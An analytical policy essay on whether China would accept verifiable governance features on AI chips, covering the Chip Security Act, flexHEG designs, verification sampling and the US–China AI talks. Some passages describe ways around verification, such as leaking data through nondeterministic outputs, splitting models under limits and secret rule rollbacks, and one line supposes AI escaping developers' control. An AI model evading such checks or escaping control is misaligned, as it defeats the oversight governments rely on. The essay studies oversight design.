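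Beijing's behaviour fits this argument. When its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025, it cited calls in the US Congress to track exported chips, a feature that would have served only Washington. But no Chinese official has publicly said what terms would make governance features on Ascend chips acceptable. Beijing does not always insist on matching concessions. In Busan it traded soybean purchases and mineral licences for tariff cuts, but it would probably be stricter about foreign monitoring than about trade.

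### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring features on American chips, but for a different purpose. The features required by the Chip Security Act would check that exported chips stay where Washington allows them. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast said that exporters need confidence that their chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military".

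The bill that went before the U.S. Congress in 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. Lawmakers have since loosened it. The version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the House defence bill in June lets the department choose among several methods:

- audits or inventories at the buyer's data centre
- regular statements from a trusted company, usually an American one, that it can account for all its chips
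- pings between the chip and a trusted server
- any other method that shows with confidence that nobody has diverted the chip

The department would have 210 days to report to Congress on the options, 270 days to propose rules and a year to make them final. If Trump signed the bill on 31 December 2026, those deadlines would fall on 29 July, 27 September and 31 December 2027. The rules would cover only data-centre chips, and the department could record where each exported chip is and who uses it.

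Huizenga's text also states that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, to mandate location checks that need physical changes to a chip, or to apply any of the rules to chips inside the United States. An Nvidia chip would therefore need a mechanism in Japan or Germany but not in Texas. Chips in allied countries would be watched more closely than chips in the United States, and only Washington would see the results.

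One clause gives Washington its own reason to want governance features on Huawei's Ascend chips. The commerce secretary could waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and did not serve national security, and if export controls had failed to deal with a large volume of foreign chips that lacked the features. Huawei's chips are the most obvious example. If they had equivalent features, Nvidia could hardly complain that tracking put it at a disadvantage to Huawei, and the secretary would have less reason to use the waiver.

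The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed Huizenga's bill 42 to 0, according to his announcement, *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*. In early December 2026, Tim Scott cleared it and the MATCH Act for the final defence bill. Eastland reports that both bills changed little in negotiations, so the final text probably resembles Huizenga's. Congress still had to pass the defence bill and Trump had to sign it. Darrell West of Brookings expects Trump to sign because the president wants the military spending, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

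If the act becomes law, Nvidia will need working location checks on the chips it sells abroad. Turning them on for chips in the United States would then be mostly a political decision, though Beijing would want stronger proof than a company's own inventory.

### The same declarations, the same checks or the same limits

Reciprocity can mean that both sides declare the same things, accept the same checks, or obey the same limits. These are very different demands when one side has much more computing power.

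Suppose the American side has 50 units of computing power and China has 1. This ratio matches estimates that China produces about 2 percent as much as the United States. The gap in chips in use is narrower, because China also imports, rents and smuggles American ones.

Under mutual declarations, each government states how many AI chips it has, where they are and who runs them. Neither loses computing power. But the American stock is 50 units and China's is 1. An American declaration that is 2 percent too low would leave out 1 unit, as much as China's entire stock, while the same percentage error in China's declaration would leave out 0.02 units. Equally accurate declarations would therefore give Beijing much more to worry about than Washington.

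Each side checks the other's declaration through attestation, location verification or inspections. Suppose verifiers want a 95 percent chance of catching tampering with 0.01 units' worth of chips. That is 1 percent of China's stock but 0.02 percent of the American side's, so a random sample of 300 chips is enough in China, while about 15,000 are needed on the American side (1 − 0.9998¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Verifiers could check that many if the chips could be checked remotely, but not if someone had to take each one apart.

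**Limits.** The table shows how different limits would work.

| Rule | American side | China | Ratio | How far China could grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 50 | 1 | 50 to 1 | As far as it can |
| Equal cap of 10 units | 10 | 1 | 10 to 1 | Tenfold |
| Equal cap of 50 units | 50 | 1 | 50 to 1 | Fiftyfold |
| Proportional cut of 20 percent | 40 | 0.8 | 50 to 1 | Not at all |

An equal cap of 10 units would cut the American side by 80 percent and the Chinese side not at all, so Washington would almost certainly refuse it. A 20 percent cut on both sides would preserve the American lead and take computing power from China, which is already short of it, so Beijing would refuse that.

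The cap of 50 is the most interesting compromise, because it would require the American side to give up nothing on the first day and would let China keep expanding its stock. If that stock doubled every year, China would reach the cap in a little under six years. Washington would in effect be agreeing to let China catch up slowly and under verification.

Lower caps would also require Beijing to watch idle chips as closely as working ones. With a cap of 10, the American side would have to switch off 40 units. If it secretly kept 5 percent of them running, it would have 2 extra units, twice China's total.

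### What researchers would ask of both sides

Aarne and Petrie call reciprocal limits "balance-of-power guarantees", meaning assurances that no major state will get so far ahead in AI that it upsets the existing balance. They worry about a feedback loop in which a country uses its lead in AI to develop better AI faster, until other countries can no longer catch up or trust their nuclear deterrents. They list seven ways to prevent this, which states could combine.

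| Guarantee | What both sides would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training inputs | Keep model size, data or training computation below a set level | The side with more chips can still use them to find better algorithms |
| Cap on total computing power | Run no more than an agreed amount | Better algorithms get more from the same chips |
| Cap on abilities | Keep models below agreed test scores | Developers could hide what a model can do |
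| Model sharing | Give the other side access to leading models | Automatic enforcement needs a trusted third party |
| Mutual veto | Let the other side block new training runs or suspend chips | In the illustration, China could stop 50 units and Washington 1 |
| Joint project | Move all frontier development into one shared programme | Both must prove that nothing happens outside it |
| Military limits | Keep armed forces at about their present size | AI could strengthen them without new weapons, for example through cyberattacks |

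Aarne and Petrie think good tracking of the chip supply chain would be enough for a cap on total computing power, without governance features. Features matter more for the cap on training inputs, because verifiers would have to see what the chips are computing. Since the American side could keep all 50 units under that cap, it would probably be easier for Washington to accept, but it would reassure Beijing less.

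Model sharing might suit Beijing better than any cap. China would get more out of its 1 unit if it ran the best model in the world, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that the model's owner could charge a market price. Chinese users could run the model privately on chips that kept them from copying it. But an American company would have to sell China access to its best model, and China is the country Washington most wants to stay ahead of.

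Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer "sovereignty guarantees", under which a country could keep its lead but would promise not to use AI to threaten others, above all by undermining their nuclear deterrents. They think lagging states should be wary of such a promise, because by the time an unforeseen new weapon appeared, they might be too weak to bargain. China would therefore do better to press for a balance-of-power guarantee now, while it still has leverage. Verifying a sovereignty guarantee could also mean monitoring a country's entire research system.

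They then describe two comprehensive agreements that could carry these guarantees. In a verification-based agreement, all the states that can make AI chips would add flexHEGs to a large share of their data-centre chips and use them to prove compliance. The chips would not block violations, so the other states would have to retaliate, probably by ending their own compliance. In the illustration, China's threat to do this is weaker, because releasing its 1 unit from the rules would worry Washington much less than releasing 50 would worry Beijing. China would need another threat, such as cutting off minerals.

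In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips would block forbidden work and accept new rules only if all members, or a large share of them, had signed the update. No government could leave overnight, but a country that makes its own chips could leave gradually by producing chips without the enforcement unit, which would give the others time to react. A state that found a way around the rules on many chips at once could refuse to sign the fix and become the only member free of the rules.

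Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, would ask both governments for much more access. Their question is how Washington and Beijing could each verify that the other is keeping a bilateral agreement. Both would first have to show where their AI chips are, either by letting inspectors count them and install cameras or by building chips that report their location.

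Both sides would then have to prove that no data centre was carrying out a forbidden training run. Each centre would keep a record of what its chips had done. Verifiers would repeat some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trusted, and check that the unexplained chip-hours were too few for a large run. Foreign officials could also interview staff and take reports from whistleblowers. The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence goes further and would let its council disable chips remotely.

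These matching demands would fall on very different industries. The American side would have to open dozens of times as much computing power to inspection, and most of that computing power belongs to private companies. Scher and Thiergart also say that most of the methods still need years of research, although inspectors can often make up for missing technology.

### What Washington would accept

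Nvidia has objected to built-in controls on its chips, and in March 2026 the industry association it belongs to called the act's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been less doubtful in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the act, said Nvidia representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review interview. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

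Nvidia has since shifted its public position too. On 30 November it announced that some cloud providers outside the United States would have to run its chip-tracking software. It also signalled that it was open to limits on exports to American adversaries, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The shift came during a scandal over its chief executive and a suspected Chinese spy, so it may not last. But tracking software on foreign customers' chips weakens any claim that the technology is impossible. It is much weaker evidence that attestation could withstand a government trying to break it.

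The military would probably be harder to persuade than Nvidia. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that the same chips go into American government and military systems, so an attacker who found a flaw in the tracking mechanism might locate or even disable them. A mechanism that let Beijing verify American chips would make this fear much stronger. No such agreement exists yet, but the Pentagon would very likely ask to be exempted from one.

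In the illustration, exempting 10 percent of each side's chips for military use would hide 5 American units and 0.1 Chinese units. The hidden American share would be five times China's whole stock. An equal exemption of 0.1 units each would be fairer to Beijing but would cover only 0.2 percent of American computing power. The American military also rents commercial computing power, so the two governments would have to argue about which data centres count as military.

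American political willingness to accept limits looks weak. In late September 2026, just after his summit with Xi, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" on AI. That is hard to reconcile with any cap or proportional cut. It does not rule out declarations or checks, which would not slow anything down, and a president could present checks on Chinese chips as a victory.

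Scher and Thiergart describe an alternative that many in Washington would prefer. If export controls and strong security around AI models preserve the American lead, the United States can control the most advanced AI through its own laws, without China's agreement, at least for a while. People who believe this have little reason to accept even the mildest reciprocity. The argument weakens as Chinese laboratories find ways to train strong models with less hardware.

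### Whether Beijing would believe an American promise

Beijing would have legal reasons to doubt that the United States would match the features on its own chips. Export-control law lets the Commerce Department set conditions on exported chips, but requiring the features on chips that stay in the country would probably take a new law or a treaty. A treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A new law could include a waiver that requires only 30 days' notice to Congress, like the one in the Chip Security Act.

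Beijing has another reason to doubt that the United States would keep matching features on its chips. In 1972 Washington and Moscow agreed to restrict missile defences, the kind of technology that Aarne and Petrie want sovereignty guarantees to cover. The United States withdrew from that treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build defences that the treaty prohibited. It gave notice and broke no rule, but a Chinese planner could expect it to abandon features on American chips in the same way if they became inconvenient.

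Beijing would need less faith in American promises if it could test the chips itself, but it would first have to trust their design. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. China could suspect that American chips contained a similar hidden flaw that let them give false answers. A design that both sides trusted might resolve this concern.

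Production would be harder to verify. Aarne and Petrie want resident representatives in every plant, including Chinese ones. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so the Chinese representatives would have to work on an island that Beijing claims as its territory. Taiwan's government might well refuse, and Washington might not want to press it. Verifiers could instead take random samples of finished chips from American data centres, which would avoid inspections in Taiwan but miss some ways of tampering.

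The chips that American companies already have would also need matching features. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of flexHEG in under two years and then retrofit it to existing chips. The American side would have to retrofit far more chips than China, and until it finished, Beijing could monitor only some of its chips.

Washington could make its promise more believable by starting early and by having each side open the same percentage of its computing power to inspection, instead of the same amount. If each side opened 10 percent, Beijing could check 5 units of American computing power in exchange for 0.1 units of its own. This first step could leave out the American military, which would make it easier to accept. But as the share rose towards 100 percent, only military sites would be left, and each remaining percentage point of American computing power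 would equal half of China's total.

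## Chip features that reveal little and give no one a remote off switch

Matching features on American chips would make a bargain fairer, but they would not make an Ascend chip safer for its owner. A chip that could leak a company's model or shut down on a foreign command is a risk even if Nvidia's chips have the same features. In the participation condition, B > C, an inducement raises B, while a better design lowers C.

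Designing the features without a remote off switch could save China a lot. Huawei's expected 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026 are worth about $30 billion at $20,000 each. If Beijing saw a 5 percent chance that a foreign government would use the features to disable a year's output, the expected loss would be $1.5 billion, which equals the low estimate for the cost of the added hardware. The real loss would probably be higher, because a shutdown would most likely come in a crisis, when China needed the chips most.

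### What Beijing would fear

Technical studies often leave out these fears. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, assess only whether verification methods would work and set sovereignty aside. Chinese officials have not published a list of conditions, so the conditions in the table below are inferred from the risks that flexHEG's designers discuss and from Beijing's questions to Nvidia about alleged backdoors.

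| Fear | What the design would have to guarantee | Proposed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiers copy a company's model, data or code | Verifiers learn only whether the owner kept the rule | Chips that return only yes or no |
| Location checks map military sites | No chip gives away its address | Answers no finer than an agreed region |
| A foreign government switches chips off | No outsider can stop particular users | Fixed rules and a guaranteed minimum of use |
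| The hardware contains hidden flaws | Neither side has to trust the other's parts | A jointly trusted design, or checks outside the chip |

### Answering only yes or no

Suppose two governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than X calculations. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe how flexHEGs could check this without showing the verifier the model or even the exact total:

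1. The flexHEG's own processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and counts the calculations behind each result.
2. It attaches a signed receipt to the result and sends both, encrypted, to the next chip.
3. As the chips combine their results, their flexHEGs add up the receipts and avoid counting the same work twice.
4. At the end, one signed statement leaves the data centre: this model took fewer than X calculations.

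The same receipts could also show that no chip time was left over for a secret training run.

Location checks can also reveal little. The chip can time a server's reply without identifying itself, work out roughly where it is, and sign only the statement that it is in an allowed area. If the server times the chip instead, the chip can add a delay to make its position less precise.

The answers reveal more if the verifier can choose the questions freely. Ten questions that each halve the possible range would narrow a secret total to about a thousandth of that range (1/2¹⁰). The two governments would therefore have to fix the questions in advance.

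They could also agree only on rules that a program can check. A flexHEG cannot detect whether someone is looking for software flaws to repair them or to exploit them. A developer might get around a limit by building one large system out of several smaller models that each stay under it. Petrie and colleagues expect that splitting a system this way would hurt its performance, so a lower limit could partly close this loophole.

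### Checks outside the chip

On-chip features require trust in the chip. In an April 2026 survey, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative concluded that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker who tampers with a chip's design or manufacture. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) cite the survey in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* as a reason to do the checking off the chip. Their proposal would need no change to the Ascend.

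A device would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. For each batch of traffic, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data and can't be used to reconstruct it. Only the hashes go to the verifier. An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass, gives the owner a copy of the signal to the verifier, so the owner can see that it carries nothing else. Both sides contribute to any random numbers the device needs, and neither controls the result.

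The owner keeps the original data. Later the verifier picks hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the matching data in a secure facility, which repeats the computation without showing the data to the verifier. If the owner has falsified 0.1 percent of the records, 3,200 random picks have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰). The number of picks needed doesn't grow with the amount of traffic.

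This would catch someone taking the results of secret work out of a data centre, but it would not directly stop the work. It would also fail if the building had another way to communicate, so someone would have to monitor the site physically. Beijing would surely refuse that at a military data centre.

Another weakness is that an AI model's answers vary slightly from run to run, which leaves room to hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Software that makes the computation exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage. DeepSeek published such software in April 2026, supposedly with little loss of speed, so a Chinese company has already done some of the work.

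Features inside the chip could eventually leave a smaller margin of error than outside devices, according to Baker and colleagues.

### Fixed rules instead of a switch

Petrie and colleagues regard a licence that lapses unless its issuer renews it as the only reliable remote off switch, because a chip's owner could block a signal telling the chip to stop. Whoever issues the licences can single out one company or country. A rule that chips work only near approved servers has the same problem, since the servers' operator could ignore a particular chip. Anonymous signals, or servers run by several countries, would make it harder to single out a chip.

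Even if a ruleset binds every chip equally and changes only when all the approving governments sign, the update process can still let a foreign government shut the chips down. Aarne and Petrie would have each version expire after perhaps three months so that owners install new rules. If Washington refused to sign the next version, every chip under the agreement would lock when the current one expired.

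Their remedy is to let some of the approvers extend the old version. If Washington and Beijing were the only approvers, they would have two options:

| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Who could stop the chips | Who could avoid new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Either government, but it would stop its own chips too | Neither |
| One | Neither | Either, by extending the old rules for its own chips |

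Beijing should prefer the version that needs only one signature. However, a government could agree to stricter rules and then secretly keep some chips on the old ones. Attestation would help, because each chip could report which rules it was running.

Two simpler arrangements give outsiders no control over the chips. In the first, chips could report compliance but enforce nothing. Aarne and Petrie say this would give governments no new power to restrict anyone. In the second, an owner could lock its own chips into a set of rules for a fixed period, say a year, and promise to renew the lock well before it expires, so that a missed renewal would give the other side some warning. The second probably suits Beijing best, because Chinese owners would lock the chips themselves.

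### A guaranteed minimum of use

If a ruleset or licence lapses, the chips need not stop altogether. They could still allow a list of uses that nobody can ever block, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. The list could include any work on a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside, and running particular models that the governments have approved as safe.

If Brookings is right that Chinese officials care most about spreading good-enough AI through the economy, a fallback that kept approved models running would protect most of what they want. Only companies training new models would still depend on foreign signatures.

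The guarantee has to be permanent to be worth anything, so owners could decline any update that narrowed it. Engineers therefore could not reliably repair a loophole. A model that both governments approved in 2027 would still be allowed in 2030, even if someone had since found a dangerous use for it. Aarne and Petrie expect the fallback to be too difficult for the first flexHEGs.

### Three ways to a design both sides trust

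All these promises depend on hardware that does what its makers claim. Aarne and Petrie describe three ways to get there.

**Reviewing an existing design.** Experts from both sides would examine an existing security processor and ask its makers to justify each choice. This is the fastest way, and open-source designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra would be good starting points. Commercial chips are less suitable because their makers are in a hurry, plan for attackers weaker than governments, and often tie the security functions closely to the rest of a proprietary chip. Reviewers could also miss a subtle flaw planted during design.

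**Building a new one together** would let Chinese and American engineers agree on each choice as they went, so a choice that nobody could justify would stand out. Aarne and Petrie think this may be necessary for the tamper-resistant enclosure, because engineers have no mathematical way to prove a physical barrier secure. This option would probably take the longest, and it needs the most cooperation between governments that distrust each other.

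A device could contain two processors, one designed and made by each bloc to the same specification, and everything would pass through both. If their outputs differed, the device would lock. A backdoor in the American processor would not work unless the Chinese one had the same backdoor, and other countries could trust the device as long as they believed the two blocs were not colluding.

The two processors would still need a trusted enclosure around the part that compares them. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one enclosure inside another, each made by a different bloc. In their illustration, this duplication raises the cost from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price, which would add $1.5 billion a year for 1.5 million Ascend chips.

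The locking rule also creates a problem for Beijing. An American processor could be designed to give a wrong answer and stop the chip, which would put an off switch in every Ascend. A better design would report the disagreement and fall back to the guaranteed minimum until inspectors had examined the device. Washington would also have to let Huawei, which is on its export blacklist, receive millions of American security processors.

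### Testing finished devices

A sound design does not help if someone alters the devices in the factory. Aarne and Petrie therefore want verifiers to pick about one in 1,000 finished devices at random and examine them closely.

Their 63 percent figure comes from the case in which a plant alters 1,000 devices. Each has a 99.9 percent chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that all of them escape is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The chance of catching at least one is

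1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

The result depends on the number of altered devices and the sampling rate, and hardly at all on the plant's total output.

| Altered devices | Testing 1 in 1,000 | Testing 3 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 95% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

With 1.5 million Ascends a year, the higher rate would mean testing 4,500 devices instead of 1,500. Even if the tests destroyed them all, the chips would cost $90 million instead of $30 million, which is small next to $30 billion of output. I expect a shortage of skilled examiners to be the tighter limit.

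 These odds assume that the examiners recognise every altered device they see. If they miss half, the 63 percent falls to 39.

Sampling would almost certainly catch a plant that altered the thousands of chips needed for a forbidden training run. It would almost never find the single altered device that, according to Aarne and Petrie, may be enough to steal a powerful model. They also want to assign devices to customers at random, so that a cheater could not collect the altered ones. That would help less in China, where the government could order any company to hand over particular devices.

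### What engineers have built

Some of the parts needed for such features already exist. Chipmakers sell processors that check their own firmware and keep data encrypted while they work on it. Petrie and colleagues report that researchers have used such functions to test a model without showing the model to the tester or the test to the developer. Cankaya and colleagues propose a scheme that includes cleaning up network traffic, which existing devices can do at 100 gigabits a second. Their own simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower. They estimate that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

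The other features are still only designs. In April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* listed flexHEG claims and attestation strong enough for a treaty among the mechanisms that need more research. That had probably changed little by the end of the year, since flexHEGs would take years to develop. The paper put remote disablement and hardware-enforced licences in the same category, so Washington could promise not to ask for an off switch on Ascends without giving up anything it could install today.

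Early versions might use simpler parts. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider retrofitted hardware, firmware changes and a modified network card as well as new circuits inside the chip. Petrie and colleagues expect the first systems to rely heavily on locks, seals and cameras, which require more outside monitoring. A deal in 2027 would therefore be harder for Beijing to accept than the same deal in 2032, unless it began with a few commercial data centres that did no military work.

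### What verifiers would lose

Each protection for Beijing also limits the verifiers. A chip that reports only that it is in China gives the same answer after someone moves it from a data centre in Guizhou to an army base. A yes-or-no check on whether a training run exceeds a limit gives the same result for a run at 10 percent as for one at 99 percent, so verifiers get no warning that a company is close to the limit.

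Verifiers can recover some of what they lose by asking better questions. Petrie and colleagues say flexible guarantees could let a data centre prove that all the chips it bought are still connected to one another. The verifiers would learn that nobody had moved any, without learning where the chips were.

The loss of a remote off switch is harder to make up for. A government could report some chips missing and then use them in secret, and nobody could disable them. One option is for Beijing alone to issue the licences that Chinese chips need to run, and to prove that it has issued none for chips it reported lost. Foreigners could then verify that the missing chips were unlicensed, but could not disable chips themselves. Petrie and colleagues warn that proving a licence does not exist is technically harder than proving that one does, and the method would not cover chips that never entered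 the system.

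## Shared catastrophic risk and the US–China AI talks

Beijing might build governance features into its chips without outside inducement if it feared AI enough. A pathogen designed with AI, or a system that escaped its developers' control, would threaten China even if it originated elsewhere, so a rule that made such disasters less likely would benefit China whoever proposed it. The lower risk would be part of B in the participation condition. The record of the US–China AI talks gives some idea of how much this motive has influenced Beijing so far.

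### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. McGuire writes that Washington sent technical experts, who described the greatest shared risks, and that Beijing sent diplomats, who complained about chip controls. Chinese accounts leave out the complaint but don't contradict him. Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, calls the meeting a "cautious but meaningful step" in an article the center published. The two governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years.

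In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. They also promised to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, according to a Chinese state television report, CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026).

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart the talks. Both governments worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Officials discussed AI on the weekend before the Washington summit in September, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported this together with that weekend's trade consultations.

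At the summit the two governments agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The two announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, except that the White House uses Trump's term "super intelligence". That is a better start than Busan, where the two sides gave different accounts of what they had agreed. But neither announcement defines an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody knows what kind of notice each side would give the other.

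It is also unclear whether the channel is operating yet. Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, told Chinese state television in the autumn that he understood it was already running. In November, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026).

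No written statement released after the talks contains the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If Bessent's account is right, the agreement is evidence against McGuire's forecast before the Beijing summit that nuclear weapons were probably the only military field in which both sides would give up the advantages of AI. But the agreement does not define a "major" operation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

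The governments had also planned a session of the AI dialogue for November. Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced a result or confirmed that the session took place.

### How Chinese officials and scholars describe the danger

Xi himself said at the 2026 World AI Forum that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI compiled the memo to show that China wants to coordinate, so it contains favourable statements rather than a balanced sample.

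Chinese officials react differently when Americans raise the same danger. On 14 September 2026, after the heads of leading American laboratories called for slower AI development, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Asked about the same calls a day later, he said countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI getting out of control. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) adds that Chinese authorities had just published the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework, and that Guo wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for global rules. Beijing seems to accept that the danger exists but not that Americans should decide how to respond.

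The most detailed Chinese proposal comes from Liu Chong, who directs a technology and strategy centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with ties to the Ministry of State Security. In an article on 28 September he argued that AI changes too fast for a fixed line between safe and unsafe, according to Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI*, a Vietnamese report. Governments should instead track how risks change and agree how strongly to respond at each level. That requires shared answers to three questions:

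- How much autonomy makes a model dangerous?
- When does a model's behaviour count as a security incident?
- When should a developer slow or stop training?

Liu wants American companies to disclose more about their closed models, but would let both countries keep their own industrial policies, core technology and model parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, a Korean report by Choi, describes the aim as a minimum of cooperation that would survive even if the technology race got worse.

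Agreeing on terms is slow. In February 2025, Tsinghua's CISS and Brookings brought experts from both countries together in Munich. The experts proposed 20 terms for AI risks, and each side then wrote its own definitions of nine, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

Other Chinese scholars favour narrow cooperation too. The newsletter aisafetychina collected their views in May 2026 in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao Qian, Sun's colleague at Tsinghua, thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and suggests exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and a channel for incidents, partly because one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for an attack. Sun would extend the nuclear promise to Britain, France and Russia and work out its details, since he doesn't expect anyone to ban AI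 from nuclear command systems altogether.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University comes closest to addressing inspection. She accepts mutual exchanges on incidents and testing methods, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into reviews that the United States alone defines. Her condition is reciprocity, which Aarne and Petrie also recommend.

As reported, none of these proposals includes checks on chips. In their discussions of monitoring built into technology, Chinese officials have mostly treated it as a threat. In July 2026 a national database of software flaws warned of a backdoor in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI global* reports that Anthropic had acknowledged adding tracking code to stop others from copying its models without permission. As with the H20, an American company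 controlled the function, so the complaint is weak evidence of how Chinese officials would view features that both governments had designed.

### A warning is easier to give than access

An incident channel might look like a first step towards inspections, but it asks much less of both governments.

| | Incident channel | Governance features |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the other side learns | The government giving the warning | Verifiers, within agreed questions |
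| When it operates | After something goes wrong | All the time |
| What a cheat could gain | Less embarrassment | Secret computing power |
| What China would need | A reporting rule and a small office | New hardware and outside access to plants |

Triolo told VOA that before the channel could work, each government would have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for passing them on. He thinks an AI agent that breaks into websites in either country is a likely trigger. ifeng's *围绕AI议题，中美后续沟通重点是什么？* (2026) quotes a Chinese scholar, Sun Bingyan, who also wants the two sides to settle which incidents need prompt notification.

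A government will often warn its rival out of self-interest. Suppose a Chinese AI agent accidentally shuts down an American hospital, and admitting it would do Beijing 2 units of harm through embarrassment. If Beijing stays silent and Washington traces the agent to China, there is a 50 percent chance that Washington takes the shutdown for an attack and retaliates, which would do Beijing 10 units of harm. If Washington is certain to trace the agent, the expected harm from silence is 5, so Beijing is better off giving the warning. If the chance of tracing is only 25 percent, the expected harm falls to 1.25, and Beijing is better off saying nothing. The channel would therefore work best for accidents that the other side would probably discover anyway.

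Governance features have to work even when a government wants to hide something. A country that secretly trains a powerful model benefits from the secrecy, so it would not disclose the training run over a hotline.

After coming close to nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow found it easier to agree on communication than on inspections. They agreed on a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the crisis, and signed a treaty against nuclear tests that August. The treaty left out underground tests because the two governments could not agree on inspections in each other's territory.

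In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren prefer a more modest model, the talks in which the US and Chinese militaries discuss incidents at sea. They think such talks last when officials meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and see some use in them. Washington could therefore endanger the channel if it demanded chip inspections too early.

Discussion of Liu's third question could still move from warnings to chips. If the two governments agreed on a point at which developers must stop training, each would want to know whether the other's developers had stopped. A promise would not be enough, so both would have a reason to want attestation or another independent check.

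### McGuire's case for pressure

McGuire accepts that terrorists with a biological weapon would threaten both countries and that the two governments will eventually have to cooperate. But he thinks Beijing cares more about falling behind. He estimates that Chinese AI is only eight months behind American AI, close enough for Beijing to believe it can catch up. As long as Beijing believes this and does not fear punishment for cheating, he expects it to refuse any meaningful limit.

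He also describes Chinese distrust of arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists have called it a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and some believe that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. He argues that the Cuban missile crisis frightened American and Soviet leaders into negotiating, and that Chinese leaders have no comparable memory.

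He sees three ways for Washington to change Beijing's position:

- **Concede.** Loosen the chip controls, let China catch up and hope that it keeps its promises.
- **Press.** Close the gaps in the controls and widen the lead to 18 or 24 months, so that Beijing wants limits on American AI badly enough to accept limits of its own.
- **Wait.** Keep current policy until a disaster frightens Beijing into cooperating.

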